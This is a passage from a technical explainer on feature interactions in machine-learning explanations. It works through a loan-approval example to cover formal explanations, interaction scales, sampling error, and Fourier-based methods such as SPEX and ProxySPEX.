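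This shortcut fails when inputs interact. For the same applicant with a probability of 0.90, switching to high debt lowers the probability by 0.10, and so does removing the guarantor. Making both changes lowers it to 0.30. Adding the separate reductions would give a minimum of 0.70 and wrongly imply that having a job is enough for approval.

In *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?*, Refaeli, Elboher and colleagues (2026) examined how much interaction between inputs makes the smallest explanation hard to find. The neural networks they studied add up several terms, each of which depends on a few inputs. If every term has only one input, the number of checks needed to find the smallest explanation grows in proportion to the number of inputs. If terms can combine even a small fixed number of inputs, the number of checks can grow exponentially in the worst case. Each check is itself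 NP-hard, because it must establish that no permitted change to the free inputs alters the decision.

They also found two ways around this. One is to use networks whose interaction terms are sparse and share few inputs. The other is to require a stronger guarantee, that the decision holds even if different terms use contradictory values for the same free input. A program can then find the worst case of each term separately. The resulting explanation is still valid but may be longer than necessary. In tests on nine benchmarks, the explanations were much shorter than those from the standard one-by-one method. However, the guarantee from Refaeli and colleagues covers only inputs within a set distance of the original case, so it is narrower than the definition above.

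For tree-based models, guaranteed (sufficient) explanations and anchors can have similar precision in practice. *Generating Global and Local Explanations for Tree-Ensemble Learning Methods* (2024) compared them and found that the sufficient explanations almost always had a precision of 1 and the anchors all exceeded their threshold of 0.95.

### Allowing some exceptions

An explanation that guarantees the decision can need an extra condition just to rule out one unlikely exception, so these explanations are often long. Probabilistic versions require only that the decision stay the same with at least a chosen probability, which depends on the population used to calculate it. *Unifying Formal Explanations* (Bassan, Huang and Katz, 2026) uses the distribution of cases that share the stated values. *Computing Probabilistic Explanations for ML Models* (Ordyniak, Rychlicki and Szeider, 2026) gives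 equal weight to every possible combination of the remaining values.

The next table compares these with Ribeiro and colleagues' sampling for the approved applicant, who has a job, low debt and no guarantor. Each entry is the probability that the bank still approves.

| Values held fixed | Others drawn from all applicants | Others drawn from matching applicants | All combinations equal |
|---|---|---|---|
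| Job | 0.65 | 0.83 | 0.75 |
| Job, no guarantor | 0.55 | 0.78 | 0.50 |
| Job, low debt | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Fixing another value can lower the probability, as adding "no guarantor" to "job" does here. The applicant was approved despite having no guarantor, so this condition rules out cases in which a guarantor would have secured approval.

This makes explanations harder to find. Suppose all combinations count equally and the required probability is 0.75. If a program first checks whether it can drop debt, it gets a probability of 0.50 for "job, no guarantor", so it keeps debt. It then drops the guarantor but cannot drop the job, so it stops at "job, low debt", even though "job" alone would have been enough. This cannot happen when an explanation must fully guarantee the outcome, because fixing more values never creates an exception. Earlier work cited by Bassan and colleagues found that finding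 a probabilistic explanation that contains no smaller one is NP-hard, even for a single decision tree. The same task takes only polynomial time for guaranteed explanations.

Bassan and colleagues proved that the difficulty largely disappears for global explanations, which explain the model as a whole and list factors without their values. The probability for a global explanation is an average over all cases, which equals the chance that two randomly drawn applicants who match on those factors get the same decision. For the loan model, it is 0.83 for job alone, 0.84 for job and guarantor, and 0.93 for job and debt.

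Adding a factor never lowers this average. Adding the guarantor as a factor makes decisions less uniform among job-holders without one but completely uniform among those with one, and the average rises overall. A program can therefore drop factors one at a time without the problem above. If the population is a fixed set of records, this takes polynomial time for any model that runs quickly, including a neural network. However, a global explanation does not tell an applicant which decision to expect or why they received it.

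### Ordered rule lists

Two anchors with different predictions can apply to the same case. Ribeiro and colleagues think this is unlikely, given the high precision of each rule, and suggest alerting the user if it happens. An ordered rule list, or decision list, avoids such conflicts because each case uses only the first row that it matches. The last row has no condition, so every case gets an answer. The rows can give decisions or, as in this list for the loan model, probabilities:

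| Row | Condition | Applicants using this row | Approval rate in this row | Rate for everyone who meets the condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | If job and low debt | 450 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| 2 | Else if guarantor | 150 | 0.53 | 0.68 |
| 3 | Else if job | 100 | 0.30 | 0.73 |
| 4 | Else | 300 | 0.075 | 0.50 |

Each approval rate holds only for cases that no earlier row matched. The third row's condition is "job", but its rate is 0.30, compared with 0.73 for all applicants with jobs. The 500 job-holders with low debt or a guarantor already matched one of the first two rows, so the third row covers only people with a job, high debt and no guarantor. In an explanation table, by contrast, a row for "job" would show 0.73 wherever it appeared.

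Changing the order of the rows also changes the rates. If the third row came first, it would apply to all 600 people with jobs and show 0.73, and no one would reach the row for job and low debt. Readers of a long list have to remember every condition that has already failed, which is one reason Ribeiro and colleagues prefer short rules that stand on their own.

Short lists make some explanations easier to compute. Ordyniak and colleagues found an algorithm that computes the smallest probabilistic explanation for lists whose rows give decisions. Its running time can grow exponentially with the number of rows but only polynomially with the number of factors, so it may still be practical for a list with many factors if the list has few rows. The same algorithm works for decision trees, where its running time depends mainly on the number of leaves for the decision that has fewer of them.

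## How interactions are read from a table and misread

A rule such as "job and low debt" shows that meeting both conditions is enough for approval, but not whether they do more together than they would separately. Checking that requires comparing four cells of the full table.

### A difference of differences

Among applicants without a guarantor, a job raises the probability of approval from 0.20 to 0.80 if debt is low, and from 0.05 to 0.30 if debt is high. The effects are 0.60 and 0.25, and the interaction of job and debt is the difference between them:

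(0.30 − 0.05) − (0.80 − 0.20) = 0.30 − 0.80 − 0.05 + 0.20 = −0.35.

The difference between the effects of debt at each job status is also −0.35, so the interaction describes the two factors jointly and does not show which one modifies the other. Its sign depends on how the factors are coded. If the form recorded "low debt" instead of "high debt", the interaction would be +0.35.

With three factors, one calculates the interaction of two of them at each value of the third and subtracts again. For applicants with a guarantor, the interaction of job and debt is 0.80 − 0.90 − 0.40 + 0.40 = −0.10. The three-factor interaction is therefore −0.10 − (−0.35) = 0.25. For k factors, the same steps lead to an alternating sum over all 2ᵏ cells,

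I = Σ (−1)^(k − m(x)) × p(x),

where p(x) is the outcome probability in cell x and m(x) is the number of factors that have the value 1 there. The cell where every factor is 1 counts positively, cells with a single 0 count negatively, cells with two count positively, and so on. The sum is zero whenever one can write the probability as a sum of terms that each leave out at least one of the k factors. Möbius and Fourier coefficients, which some methods estimate without filling the whole table, are closely related sums.

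*Moving from two- to multi-way interactions among binary risk factors* (Katsoulis and Bamia, 2020) distinguishes this sum from the total excess, which is the joint effect of all the factors minus the sum of their separate effects. In the loan model, an applicant with no job, low debt and no guarantor has a probability of 0.20. Changed one at a time, a job raises this by 0.60, high debt lowers it by 0.15 and a guarantor raises it by 0.20, for a sum of 0.65. Changing all three together raises it by 0.60, so the total excess is −0.05. It is this small because the interactions nearly cancel: −0.35 for job and debt, −0.10 for job and guarantor, 0.15 for debt and guarantor, and 0.25 for all three. A reader who saw only the total excess could wrongly conclude that the factors roughly add up.

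Katsoulis and Bamia found a similar mixture in data on 15,903 Greek women. The outcome was the relative risk of death, and the factors were smoking, obesity and low adherence to a Mediterranean diet. The total excess was 1.20, made up of 1.98 for the three-factor interaction and −0.78 for the pairs combined. Neither the total nor any of the pairs was statistically significant, so the figures are more useful as an example of the calculation than as evidence about diet.

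### Probabilities, ratios and log-odds

The −0.35 is an interaction on the scale of probabilities. The same four cells give different answers on other scales:

| Scale | Effect of a job, low debt | Effect of a job, high debt | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | +0.60 | +0.25 | −0.35 |
| Ratio of probabilities | × 4 | × 6 | × 1.5 |
| Log-odds | +2.77 (odds × 16) | +2.10 (odds × 8.1) | −0.68 |

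High debt weakens the effect of a job when the effect is measured as a difference in probability or log-odds, but strengthens it when measured as a ratio of probabilities. Such disagreements are hard to avoid. Let c be the probability with neither factor present, and a and b the probabilities with only one of them. The probability with both present must be a + b − c for there to be no interaction on differences in probability, and ab/c for there to be none on ratios. Both can hold only if (a − c)(b − c) = 0, so that one of the factors has no effect by itself. *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data* states that if two factors both cause an outcome, the effect of one will vary with the other on at least one of these scales.

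Probabilities suit questions about numbers of people. Among 100 applicants with low debt, the model would approve 60 more if all of them had jobs than if none did. Among 100 with high debt, it would approve only 25 more. *Interpretation of interaction* (Berrington de González and Cox, 2007) discusses a study of lung cancer in which the researchers had a question of this kind, whether asbestos workers needed special help to stop smoking. Compared with people who neither smoked nor had worked with asbestos, the risk was 21.7 times as high for people who only smoked, 10.2 times for people exposed only to asbestos, and 43.1 times for people with both risks. Multiplying the separate risks would predict 221.3, and adding the separate increases would predict 30.9. The result was compatible with addition, which suggested that smoking caused about as many extra cases per thousand asbestos workers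 as per thousand other people, and that a special programme was unnecessary. The evidence for this was thin, because smoking added 32.9 to the relative risk of exposed people and 20.7 to that of others, and the confidence interval for people with both risks ran from 20.1 to 88.6.

Ratios suit questions about relative chances, but the answer depends on which outcome one counts. Having a job multiplies the probability of denial by 0.25 if debt is low and by 0.74 if it is high, so it reduces that probability proportionally more for people with low debt. With differences in probability or log-odds, switching from approvals to denials only reverses the sign.

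Log-odds are appropriate for checking whether a logistic regression could reproduce the table without an interaction term. They also account for how little room a factor has to change a probability near 0 or 1. Suppose a job multiplied the odds by 16 whatever the debt. It would then raise the probability for an applicant with high debt from 0.05 to 0.46, and the interaction on probabilities would still be −0.19. A model that is additive on log-odds could therefore produce more than half of the −0.35 interaction.

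The interaction can even have opposite signs on the two scales. If the model gave job-holders with high debt a probability of 0.50, a job would multiply their odds by 19. The interaction would then be +0.17 on the log-odds scale but −0.15 on the probability scale. On the blog Data Colada, Simonsohn (2017) drew attention to an economics paper that makes this point about logistic regression and was then among the ten most cited of the century. Many researchers still overlook the point. *Inappropriate Evaluation of Effect Modifications Based on Categorical Outcomes*, a review of 52 reports of randomized trials, found that 45 looked for differences between patients only on relative scales. Of the 41 that used nonlinear models, at least 39 misinterpreted the interaction coefficient.

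None of the scales reveals a mechanism by itself. According to *Strengthening the Reporting of Observational Studies in Epidemiology (STROBE)*, neither additive nor multiplicative models point to a particular biological mechanism. When the appropriate scale is unclear, it is reasonable to report more than one. *A shape-constrained regression and wild bootstrap framework for reproducible drug synergy testing* recommends this for drug-combination experiments, with log-odds as the default for outcomes between 0 and 1.

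### Interactions that no change of scale removes

Berrington de González and Cox call an interaction removable if some transformation of the outcome makes the effects additive. The interaction of job and debt without a guarantor is removable. If we replace the probabilities 0.05, 0.20, 0.30 and 0.80 with their ranks, 0 to 3, a job changes the rank by two at either level of debt. But ranks would be a poor basis for a bank's decisions, and Berrington de González and Cox advise against removing an interaction by using a scale that is hard to interpret.

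An interaction is removable if it is positive on one increasing scale and negative on another, because adding the two scales in the right proportion gives a third increasing scale on which it is zero. For example, the three-factor interaction in the loan model is 0.25 on the probability scale and −0.14 on the log-odds scale.

Putting the probabilities on another increasing scale cannot remove a reversal, in which a factor raises the outcome in one group and lowers it in another. Berrington de González and Cox cite a British study of a type of hormone replacement therapy and cancer of the womb lining. Among women of normal weight, those who had ever used the therapy had 1.54 times the risk of those who never had, while among obese women they had 0.67 times the risk. A change of scale also cannot remove an interaction in which the effect disappears completely in one group, because equal probabilities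 stay equal and unequal ones stay unequal. For example, among loan applicants without a job, high debt lowers the probability from 0.20 to 0.05 if they have no guarantor, but leaves it at 0.40 if they have one.

Geneticists, who treat mutations as factors and an organism's fitness as the outcome, have worked out how often the order of the cells alone proves an interaction. *Inferring genetic interactions from comparative fitness data* (Crona, Gavryushkin and colleagues, 2017) shows that 16 of the 24 possible orders of four cells prove an interaction between two factors, and 16,128 of the 40,320 orders of eight cells prove a three-factor interaction. To test an order, one goes from the highest cell to the lowest, keeping a running count of the cells with an even number of 1s and another of those with an odd number. If the count for one type is never behind the other, each cell of the other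 type can be paired with a higher cell of the first, so the alternating sum has the same sign on every increasing scale.

With two factors, the order of the outcomes fits an additive model exactly when neither factor's effect changes sign. *Additive and multiplicative probabilistic models of infant looking times* gives a common version of this rule, that a change of scale can remove any interaction whose lines do not cross on a graph. Crona (2020), in *Rank orders and signed interactions in evolutionary biology*, shows that the rule fails for three factors. In her counterexample, every factor always raises the outcome. Without the third factor, the first gives 1.10 and the second 1.12. With the third factor present, the first gives 1.22 and the second 1.19. No change of scale can make these outcomes additive, because in an additive model the same factor would give the higher outcome in both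 cases. Of the 40,320 possible orders of the outcomes for three factors, 384 have no effect that changes sign, and only 96 of those fit an additive model.

### What smaller tables hide or invent

An interaction may not show up in any table that leaves out one of its factors. Suppose applicants answer three yes-or-no questions, and a model approves those who answer yes to only one or all three. Half of all applicants answer yes to each question, independently of their other answers. Every table of one or two factors then shows 0.5 in every cell, but the full table has four cells at 0 and four at 1, and its three-factor interaction is 4.

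Programs that build up combinations step by step miss such cases. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* repeats advice to consider a combination of factors only if all its smaller combinations showed significant interactions. This saves a lot of computation, and interactions usually do weaken quickly as factors are added, but the advice would rule out the only combination that matters here. The smaller tables hide the pattern completely only because the answers are evenly split. If 60% of applicants answered yes to each question, the one-factor tables would show 0.52 and 0.48, and the two-factor tables 0.6 and 0.4.

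Averaging over a left-out factor can also cancel opposite effects. *General Pitfalls* gives a simulation with three inputs drawn evenly between −1 and 1. The outcome falls by 6 for each unit of the second input if the third is negative, and rises by 6 otherwise. A random forest trained on 1,000 cases learned both patterns, but its partial dependence on the second input was almost flat. *Peeking Inside the Black Box* (Goldstein, Kapelner and colleagues, 2013) proposes drawing a separate curve for each case instead of only the average. In the simulation, about half of these curves would rise and half would fall. The curves would show that something interacts with the second input, but not what, so the next step is a table or plot with a further factor.

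Averaging can create an interaction too, if the table uses observational filling. Imagine a model that reads only the guarantor entry and approves with probability 0.8 if there is a guarantor and 0.2 if there is not. Applied to the 1,000 loan applicants, it gives this table of job and debt:

| | Low debt | High debt |
|---|---|---|
| No job | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Job | 0.33 | 0.40 |

The model uses neither job nor debt, yet in the table a job seems to lower the probability of approval for people with low debt and raise it for people with high debt. No change of scale could remove this interaction of 0.27. As with the home phone, the pattern comes only from the population, in this case from which people have guarantors. With interventional filling, all four cells would be 0.35.

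The same thing distorts real interactions. In the original loan model, the interaction of job and debt is −0.35 without a guarantor and −0.10 with one. A table of only job and debt gives −0.29 with interventional filling, which is the average of those two values weighted by how common guarantors are. Observational filling gives −0.16.

Even interventional filling can create an interaction on the log-odds scale. Suppose two factors each add 2 to a starting log-odds of −2, and a third factor, present in half of all cases, adds 4, with no interactions on this scale. After averaging the probabilities over the third factor, the cells are 0.50 with neither of the first two factors, 0.74 with one and 0.94 with both. In log-odds, these are 0, 1.05 and 2.74, so the two factors appear to have an interaction of 0.63.

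Correlated inputs make an interaction hard to estimate, because the estimate depends on all four cells and strong correlation leaves few records in two of them. Take 1,000 records with an outcome rate of 0.5 in every cell. If each cell has 250 records, the interaction has a standard error of 0.063. If two cells have 490 records each and the other two have ten each, the standard error is 0.23, and adding records to the full cells would barely reduce it. Running a model on made-up cases fills the sparse cells only by extrapolation, which *General Pitfalls* describes as especially misleading for models that rely on interactions. The paper also notes that two inputs with a correlation near zero can still be strongly dependent, so counting the records in each cell is a safer check than calculating a correlation.

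### The sampling error of an interaction

When each run of a model returns only a decision, every cell has a sampling error, and an interaction combines the errors of all its cells. Suppose N runs are spread evenly over the 2ᵏ cells, and the probability is about p in each. A cell then has N/2ᵏ runs, so its variance is 2ᵏ × p(1 − p)/N. The alternating sum adds or subtracts 2ᵏ independent cells, and variances add in either case, so its variance is 2ᵏ times as large again. The standard error is the square root:

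2ᵏ × √(p(1 − p)/N).

For p = 0.5, where the error is largest, this gives:

| Factors | Cells | Standard error, 1,000 runs | Standard error, 10,000 runs | Runs needed for 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.032 | 0.010 | 400 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.063 | 0.020 | 1,600 |
| 3 | 8 | 0.126 | 0.040 | 6,400 |
| 5 | 32 | 0.506 | 0.160 | 102,400 |

The row for one factor gives the standard error of an ordinary effect. Each further factor doubles that error, which quadruples the number of runs needed for the same precision. With 1,000 runs, an interaction of −0.35 between two factors would be more than five standard errors from zero, but an interaction of 0.25 among three factors would be only about two standard errors from zero. Extreme interactions are easier to detect, because the largest possible value also doubles with each factor. The odd-number model's interaction of 4 would be obvious with far fewer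 than 1,000 runs.

In *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023), the statistician Andrew Gelman gives a rule of thumb for an interaction half as large as the main effect, such as when a treatment adds 25 in one group and 15 in another. Because the error is also twice as large, estimating the interaction with the same relative precision takes 4² = 16 times as many people. If the interaction is as large as the main effect, it takes four times as many, and if it is twice as large, no more are needed. For job and debt without a guarantor, the average effect of a job is 0.425 and the interaction is 0.35, so the factor is about six.

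Reversals are easier to find for a similar reason. If a factor adds 20 in one group and nothing in the other, the interaction is 20, but if it subtracts 20 in the other group, the interaction is 40. *In Search of the Lost Interaction* describes a comparison in which a study was nearly three times as likely to detect a crossing interaction as a non-crossing one.

Small studies also exaggerate the interactions they find. Gelman describes a study with an 80% chance of detecting its main effect. If the interaction is half the size of the main effect, the chance of detecting it is only 10%. The interaction estimates that reach statistical significance are on average more than three times the true size, because only a large overestimate can pass the threshold. He concludes that researchers with such data should accept the uncertainty and stop looking for significant interactions.

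### Searching for the largest interaction

People rarely test just one interaction. *General Pitfalls* calculates that 50 independent tests at the 5% level have a 92% chance of giving at least one false positive. Twenty yes-or-no factors have 190 pairs, 1,140 sets of three and 15,504 sets of five. If none of these combinations mattered, about ten pairs and 57 sets of three would look significant at the 5% level.

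The largest estimate is particularly unreliable. Suppose a model approves half of all cases at random, and we estimate every interaction among 20 irrelevant factors from the same 1,000 evenly spread runs. If the estimates are roughly independent, the largest estimated interaction would typically be about 0.18 among pairs, 0.43 among sets of three and 2.1 among sets of five. Anyone who reported only the largest three-factor estimate, with its ordinary standard error of 0.126, would seem to have strong evidence of an interaction.

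The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests. For 1,140 sets of three, an estimate would have to exceed about 0.52, compared with 0.25 for a single test chosen in advance. This excludes most chance findings, but it would miss an interaction as large as the loan model's 0.25. If fresh runs are practical, a better check is to search in the first half of the runs and estimate only the few best candidates in the second.

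Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Error-controlled non-additive interaction discovery in machine learning models*, control the false discovery rate, the expected share of reported interactions that are false. Their method, Diamond, creates a "knockoff" of every input, a dummy that relates to the other inputs just as the original does but adds no information about the outcome. Diamond then trains a model on the originals and knockoffs together. Any interaction that involves a knockoff must be spurious, so Diamond uses the number of these that score highly to estimate how many high-scoring pairs of original inputs are also spurious.

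Existing interaction scores did not work for comparing real inputs with knockoffs, because two real inputs can get a high joint score when each matters by itself, while knockoffs have no separate effects to inflate theirs. Diamond therefore removes the separate effects from the scores before comparing them. In ten simulations with 30 inputs, of which ten mattered, it kept the false discovery rate below the 20% target for several kinds of model, while three alternative procedures did not. Diamond has to train a new model with twice as many inputs, so it can find interactions in data but can't show which interactions an existing model uses.

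### Interactions in a single prediction

An applicant may want to know how an interaction affected one decision. SHAP scores don't show this, because they divide each interaction among the factors involved and add the shares to the factors' separate effects. Oh's method for single predictions keeps the two apart. For each factor, it compares the case being explained with many background cases, using four runs of the model for each comparison:

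interaction effect = v(x) − v(x with z's value) − v(z with x's value) + v(z).

Here x is the case, z is a background case, and v is the model's output. The two middle runs swap only the factor in question. The expression is again a difference of differences, with everything else about the case as the second factor. The first two terms give the factor's *in-context effect*, and the last two, with their signs reversed, give its *standalone effect*.

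An applicant with no job, high debt and a guarantor has a probability of 0.40. Giving everyone in the population high debt would lower the average probability from 0.50 to 0.31, so the standalone effect of high debt is −0.19. For this applicant, changing the debt entry leaves the probability at 0.40, so the in-context effect is 0 and the interaction effect is +0.19.

Oh then assigns each factor one of six labels. A factor can be inactive or standalone (it acts the same way alone and in context), or the context can amplify, reverse or weaken its effect. A weakened factor is redundant if the other inputs already produce at least half of the lost effect, and gated otherwise. The applicant's other entries lower the average probability by 0.10, just over half of the lost 0.19, so high debt is redundant here. With a slightly different population, it would be gated.

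An interaction value alone can't distinguish these last two labels. Suppose two inputs are each high half the time. One model approves if either is high, and both are high for the applicant. Another approves only if both are high, and only the first is high for the applicant. The pairwise Shapley interaction is −0.25 in both cases, even though either input would have been enough in the first model, while the low input cancels the effect of the high one in the second.

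In tests with known answers, Oh's method correctly identified 74% of redundant and 76% of gated cases. Labels based only on the signs and sizes of interaction values got none of these cases right. But Oh's rules worked about equally well when applied to Shapley interaction values together with the combined score of the other inputs, so the improvement comes from the rules, not the new way of calculating effects. For finding which pairs interact, Oh's method had a precision of 86–91%, slightly lower than the 94–95% of a Shapley-based method.

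On four real datasets, 45–57% of pairs of nearly equal SHAP scores had different labels. This counts only the 812 of 3,360 labels that were active and stable under resampling. The labels also depend on the cut-off below which an effect counts as irrelevant. Labels for fitted models agreed with those for the true functions only 60–70% of the time with a cut-off of 1% of the output's standard deviation, and 97% of the time with a cut-off of 20%.

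Interactions with opposite signs can still cancel when averaged over many predictions. In a model of medical insurance charges, the context added about $7,200 to the effect of smoking for smokers with a body mass index of 30 or more, and subtracted about $8,800 from it for other smokers. Because of this cancellation, Oh also reports the average size of an interaction regardless of its sign.

Ignoring signs too early can also make inputs appear to interact when they don't. Massi (2026), in *IMEX*, takes the absolute value of the change in a prediction when two inputs are removed together and when each is removed alone. The pair's interaction score is how far the joint change is from the sum of the separate changes. Suppose one input adds 0.3 to a prediction and another subtracts 0.3, with no interaction. Removing both changes nothing, but the absolute values of the separate changes add up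 to 0.6, so the pair gets a score of 0.6. Massi tested the scores for single inputs on simulated data, but not the scores for pairs.

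## Estimating interactions without filling the whole table

Calculating an interaction directly requires a cell for every combination of the factors involved, which is impractical when a model reads hundreds of words. If each word of a 100-word film review were a factor, the table would have about 10³⁰ cells. Several recent methods can be used to search for the largest interactions in such a table with a few thousand or tens of thousands of model runs.

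In these tables, each input is either kept or masked, meaning replaced with something uninformative. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) replaces each masked word with a placeholder for an unknown word and blurs the masked parts of images. In one of its examples, a review classifier scores the sentence "Her acting never fails to impress" as positive, but masking "never" turns the score negative. Methods that score words separately credit both "never" and "fails" with making the review positive, although the meaning comes from the two words together.

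The cells can hold values other than probabilities. For the review classifier, they hold the model's raw score for "positive", and for a model that writes text, a measure of how likely the model still is to give its original answer. Each table describes a single input, since another review would contain different words.

### The Fourier and Möbius transforms

A transform converts the 2ⁿ cells of a masking table into 2ⁿ other numbers, one for each combination of inputs, without losing information. The four loan cells for applicants without a guarantor are a small example if 0 means masked and 1 means kept, so that no job and low debt each count as masked.

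| Inputs in the combination | Cell where only these are 1 | Fourier coefficient | Möbius term |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.20 | 0.3375 | 0.20 |
| Job | 0.80 | −0.2125 | 0.60 |
| Debt | 0.05 | 0.1625 | −0.15 |
| Job and debt | 0.30 | −0.0875 | −0.35 |

The Möbius terms are the differences from the previous section, starting from the cell where everything is masked. A job adds 0.60, high debt subtracts 0.15, and their interaction is −0.35. Each cell is the sum of the terms for all the combinations it contains, so the cell with both a job and high debt is 0.20 + 0.60 − 0.15 − 0.35 = 0.30.

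A Fourier coefficient is an average over all the cells, with some signs reversed:

F(T) = (1/2ⁿ) Σ (−1)^|S∩T| × f(S),

where f(S) is the cell in which the inputs in S are kept, and |S∩T| is how many of them belong to the combination T. For a job, this gives (0.20 + 0.05 − 0.80 − 0.30)/4 = −0.2125, or minus half the average effect of a job. For job and debt, it gives a quarter of their interaction. Adding up the coefficients with the same sign rule recovers the cells. The cell for a job and low debt, for example, is 0.3375 + 0.2125 + 0.1625 + 0.0875 = 0.80.

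Both transforms have as many numbers as the table, so they save space only if most of those numbers are zero or close to it. The same function can have few nonzero numbers in one transform and many in the other. A parity function, which is +1 if an even number of k inputs are kept and −1 if an odd number are, has one nonzero Fourier coefficient but 2ᵏ nonzero Möbius terms. The odd-number model from the previous section differs from it only by a scaling and a constant. An AND rule, which gives 1 only if all k inputs are kept, has one nonzero Möbius term but 2ᵏ nonzero Fourier coefficients. An AND of 20 inputs has over a million Fourier coefficients, each about a millionth in size.

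The number of Möbius terms also depends on which state counts as masked. A rule that gives 1 if at least one of k inputs is kept has 2ᵏ − 1 terms. If the two states swapped roles, the same rule would have only a constant and one other term. The swap changes the signs of Fourier coefficients but not their sizes.

Kang and colleagues chose the Fourier transform partly because it is less sensitive to errors than the Möbius transform. Suppose every cell in a table of ten inputs has an independent error of about 0.05. A Möbius term for five inputs adds and subtracts 32 cells, so its error is about 0.05 × √32 = 0.28. A Fourier coefficient averages all 1,024 cells, so its error is about 0.0016. Multiplying the coefficient by 32 gives the average interaction of the five inputs, with an error of only about 0.05.

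### How SPEX finds the large coefficients

SPEX works if only a few Fourier coefficients are large (the *sparsity* assumption) and each of these involves only a few inputs, usually five or fewer. It then has to identify these coefficients without filling the table.

The loan model's four-run covering array (000, 011, 101 and 110) could not separate the effect of a job from the interaction between debt and guarantor. In Fourier terms, it gives only the sum of the two coefficients, −0.15. Switching the guarantor entry in every run gives the other four cells of the table. The switch reverses the sign of every coefficient that involves the guarantor, so the new runs give the job coefficient minus the debt-guarantor coefficient, −0.2875. Both results are negative, so the job coefficient must be the larger in magnitude. Their average equals the job coefficient, about −0.219.

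For a 100-word review, SPEX does the same on a larger scale:

1. It draws eight random patterns of words and combines them in every possible way, which gives 2⁸ = 256 masks. Transforming the model's 256 outputs gives 256 sums, and each coefficient of the full table contributes to exactly one of them.
2. It repeats these runs 40 times, switching a different set of words between kept and masked each time. If a sum contains only one large coefficient, the sign changes across the repeats show which words that coefficient involves.
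3. It chooses the sets of words using an error-correcting code, a technique developed for sending messages over noisy channels. The small coefficients in the same sum act as noise and can make some of the signs wrong, but the code can still identify the words if there are not too many errors.
4. It does all this for three independent sets of masks. Once it has found a coefficient, it subtracts it from the sums in all three sets, which may leave another large coefficient on its own.

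This takes 3 × 256 × 41 = 31,488 runs. For reviews of 64 to 127 words, Kang and colleagues found an average of 118 coefficients. If these fall into the 256 sums at random, each has a 63% chance of being alone in its sum in a given set, and a 95% chance of being alone in at least one of the three sets.

The number of runs grows slowly with input length, reaching 43,008 for inputs of 974 to 1,992 words. However, the design is inefficient for short inputs. With 14 inputs, it requires 21,504 masks, while the full table has only 16,384 cells.

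### Testing the estimates

The coefficients that SPEX keeps form a simplified model, which can predict the output for any mask. Kang and colleagues tested these predictions on 10,000 random masks for each input. They measured *faithfulness* by R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average.

| Task and inputs | Number of inputs | SPEX | Best method without interactions |
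|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, words | 8–15 | 1.00 | 0.84 |
| Film reviews, words | 64–127 | 0.87 | 0.66 |
| Film reviews, words | 1,024–2,047 | 0.71 | 0.59 |
| Reasoning about a passage, words | 32–63 | 0.58 | 0.29 |
| Reasoning about a passage, words | 512–1,023 | 0.55 | 0.48 |
| Questions across several articles, sentences | 8–15 | 0.87 | 0.38 |
| Questions across several articles, sentences | 64–127 | 0.63 | 0.53 |

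Including interactions clearly improves the predictions, but much of the variation remains unexplained for long inputs. Methods that estimate every interaction up to a fixed size were about as accurate as SPEX for short inputs, and slightly better in three groups. The largest gap, 0.72 against 0.67, was for questions with 16 to 31 sentences. SPEX's main advantage is that it can run on inputs too long for those methods.

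A high R² also doesn't mean that the method has found all the important interactions. If we drop the interaction coefficient for the four loan cells, R² is still 0.90, even though the true interaction between job and debt is −0.35. The simplified model also predicts a probability of −0.04 for an applicant with high debt and no job.

### ProxySPEX

SPEX can need too many runs to be practical for a large model. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) achieves the same faithfulness with about a tenth as many runs by also assuming that large interactions are hierarchical. If three words have a large coefficient together, the pairs within them should usually have large coefficients too.

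They checked this on 20 samples from a review task and an image-captioning task. When they removed one input from the combinations with the largest coefficients SPEX found, more than 80% of the resulting combinations also had coefficients among the largest. An AND rule produces this pattern automatically, because every subset of its inputs has a Fourier coefficient of the same size. The hierarchy therefore does not show that the smaller combinations have separate effects.

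ProxySPEX runs the model on random masks and trains boosted decision trees, a sum of many small trees, to predict the outputs. It then calculates the Fourier coefficients of the trees, which requires no more runs of the model. At each split, the calculation takes half the sum and half the difference of the two branches' coefficients. For example, a tree for the four loan cells could split on job and then on debt. The branch without a job has cells of 0.20 and 0.05, so half their sum is 0.125 and half their difference is 0.075. The branch with a job gives 0.55 and 0.25. Combining the two branches in the same way gives

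- (0.125 + 0.55)/2 = 0.3375 for the constant
- (0.125 − 0.55)/2 = −0.2125 for job
- (0.075 + 0.25)/2 = 0.1625 for debt
- (0.075 − 0.25)/2 = −0.0875 for job and debt.

Butler and colleagues kept only the largest coefficients and found that about 200 were enough to preserve the trees' accuracy. For a review of 256 words, they allowed between 4,096 and 16,384 runs. Across four datasets, ProxySPEX was about 15% to 25% more faithful than a linear model without interactions. Compared with SPEX, it reduced the number of runs more than the total time, because training the trees also takes time. It was about three times as fast as SPEX for a small review classifier and five times as fast for a larger model of images and text.

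The trees do poorly when the hierarchy is missing. Butler and colleagues simulated a function with ten large coefficients, each for a random set of five inputs and none for the smaller sets within them, and the trees could not learn it well. The odd-number model has the same structure. A tree has no good first split for it because no single question helps predict the outcome. SPEX is better suited to such a function if it involves few enough inputs.

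### Shapley values as summaries of the table

Shapley values also come from the masking table. Heidari and colleagues give a formula that uses the Möbius terms:

φᵢ = Σ m(S)/|S|,

where the sum runs over all combinations S that include input i, m(S) is the Möbius term, and |S| is the number of inputs in S. Each interaction is thus split equally among the inputs involved.

For a loan applicant with a job, high debt and no guarantor, Shapley values split the interaction of −0.35 equally between the job and the debt. The job gets 0.60 − 0.35/2 = 0.425 and the debt gets −0.15 − 0.35/2 = −0.325. These add up to 0.10, the difference between the applicant's probability of 0.30 and the masked cell's 0.20. If we knew only the two Shapley values and the two probabilities, the interaction could be anything from −0.75 to −0.25. With 20 inputs, 20 Shapley values summarize over a million cells.

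Kang and colleagues derive the Fourier version of the formula, which contains only coefficients for odd numbers of inputs. Two models could therefore differ in every coefficient for pairs of inputs and still have identical Shapley values.

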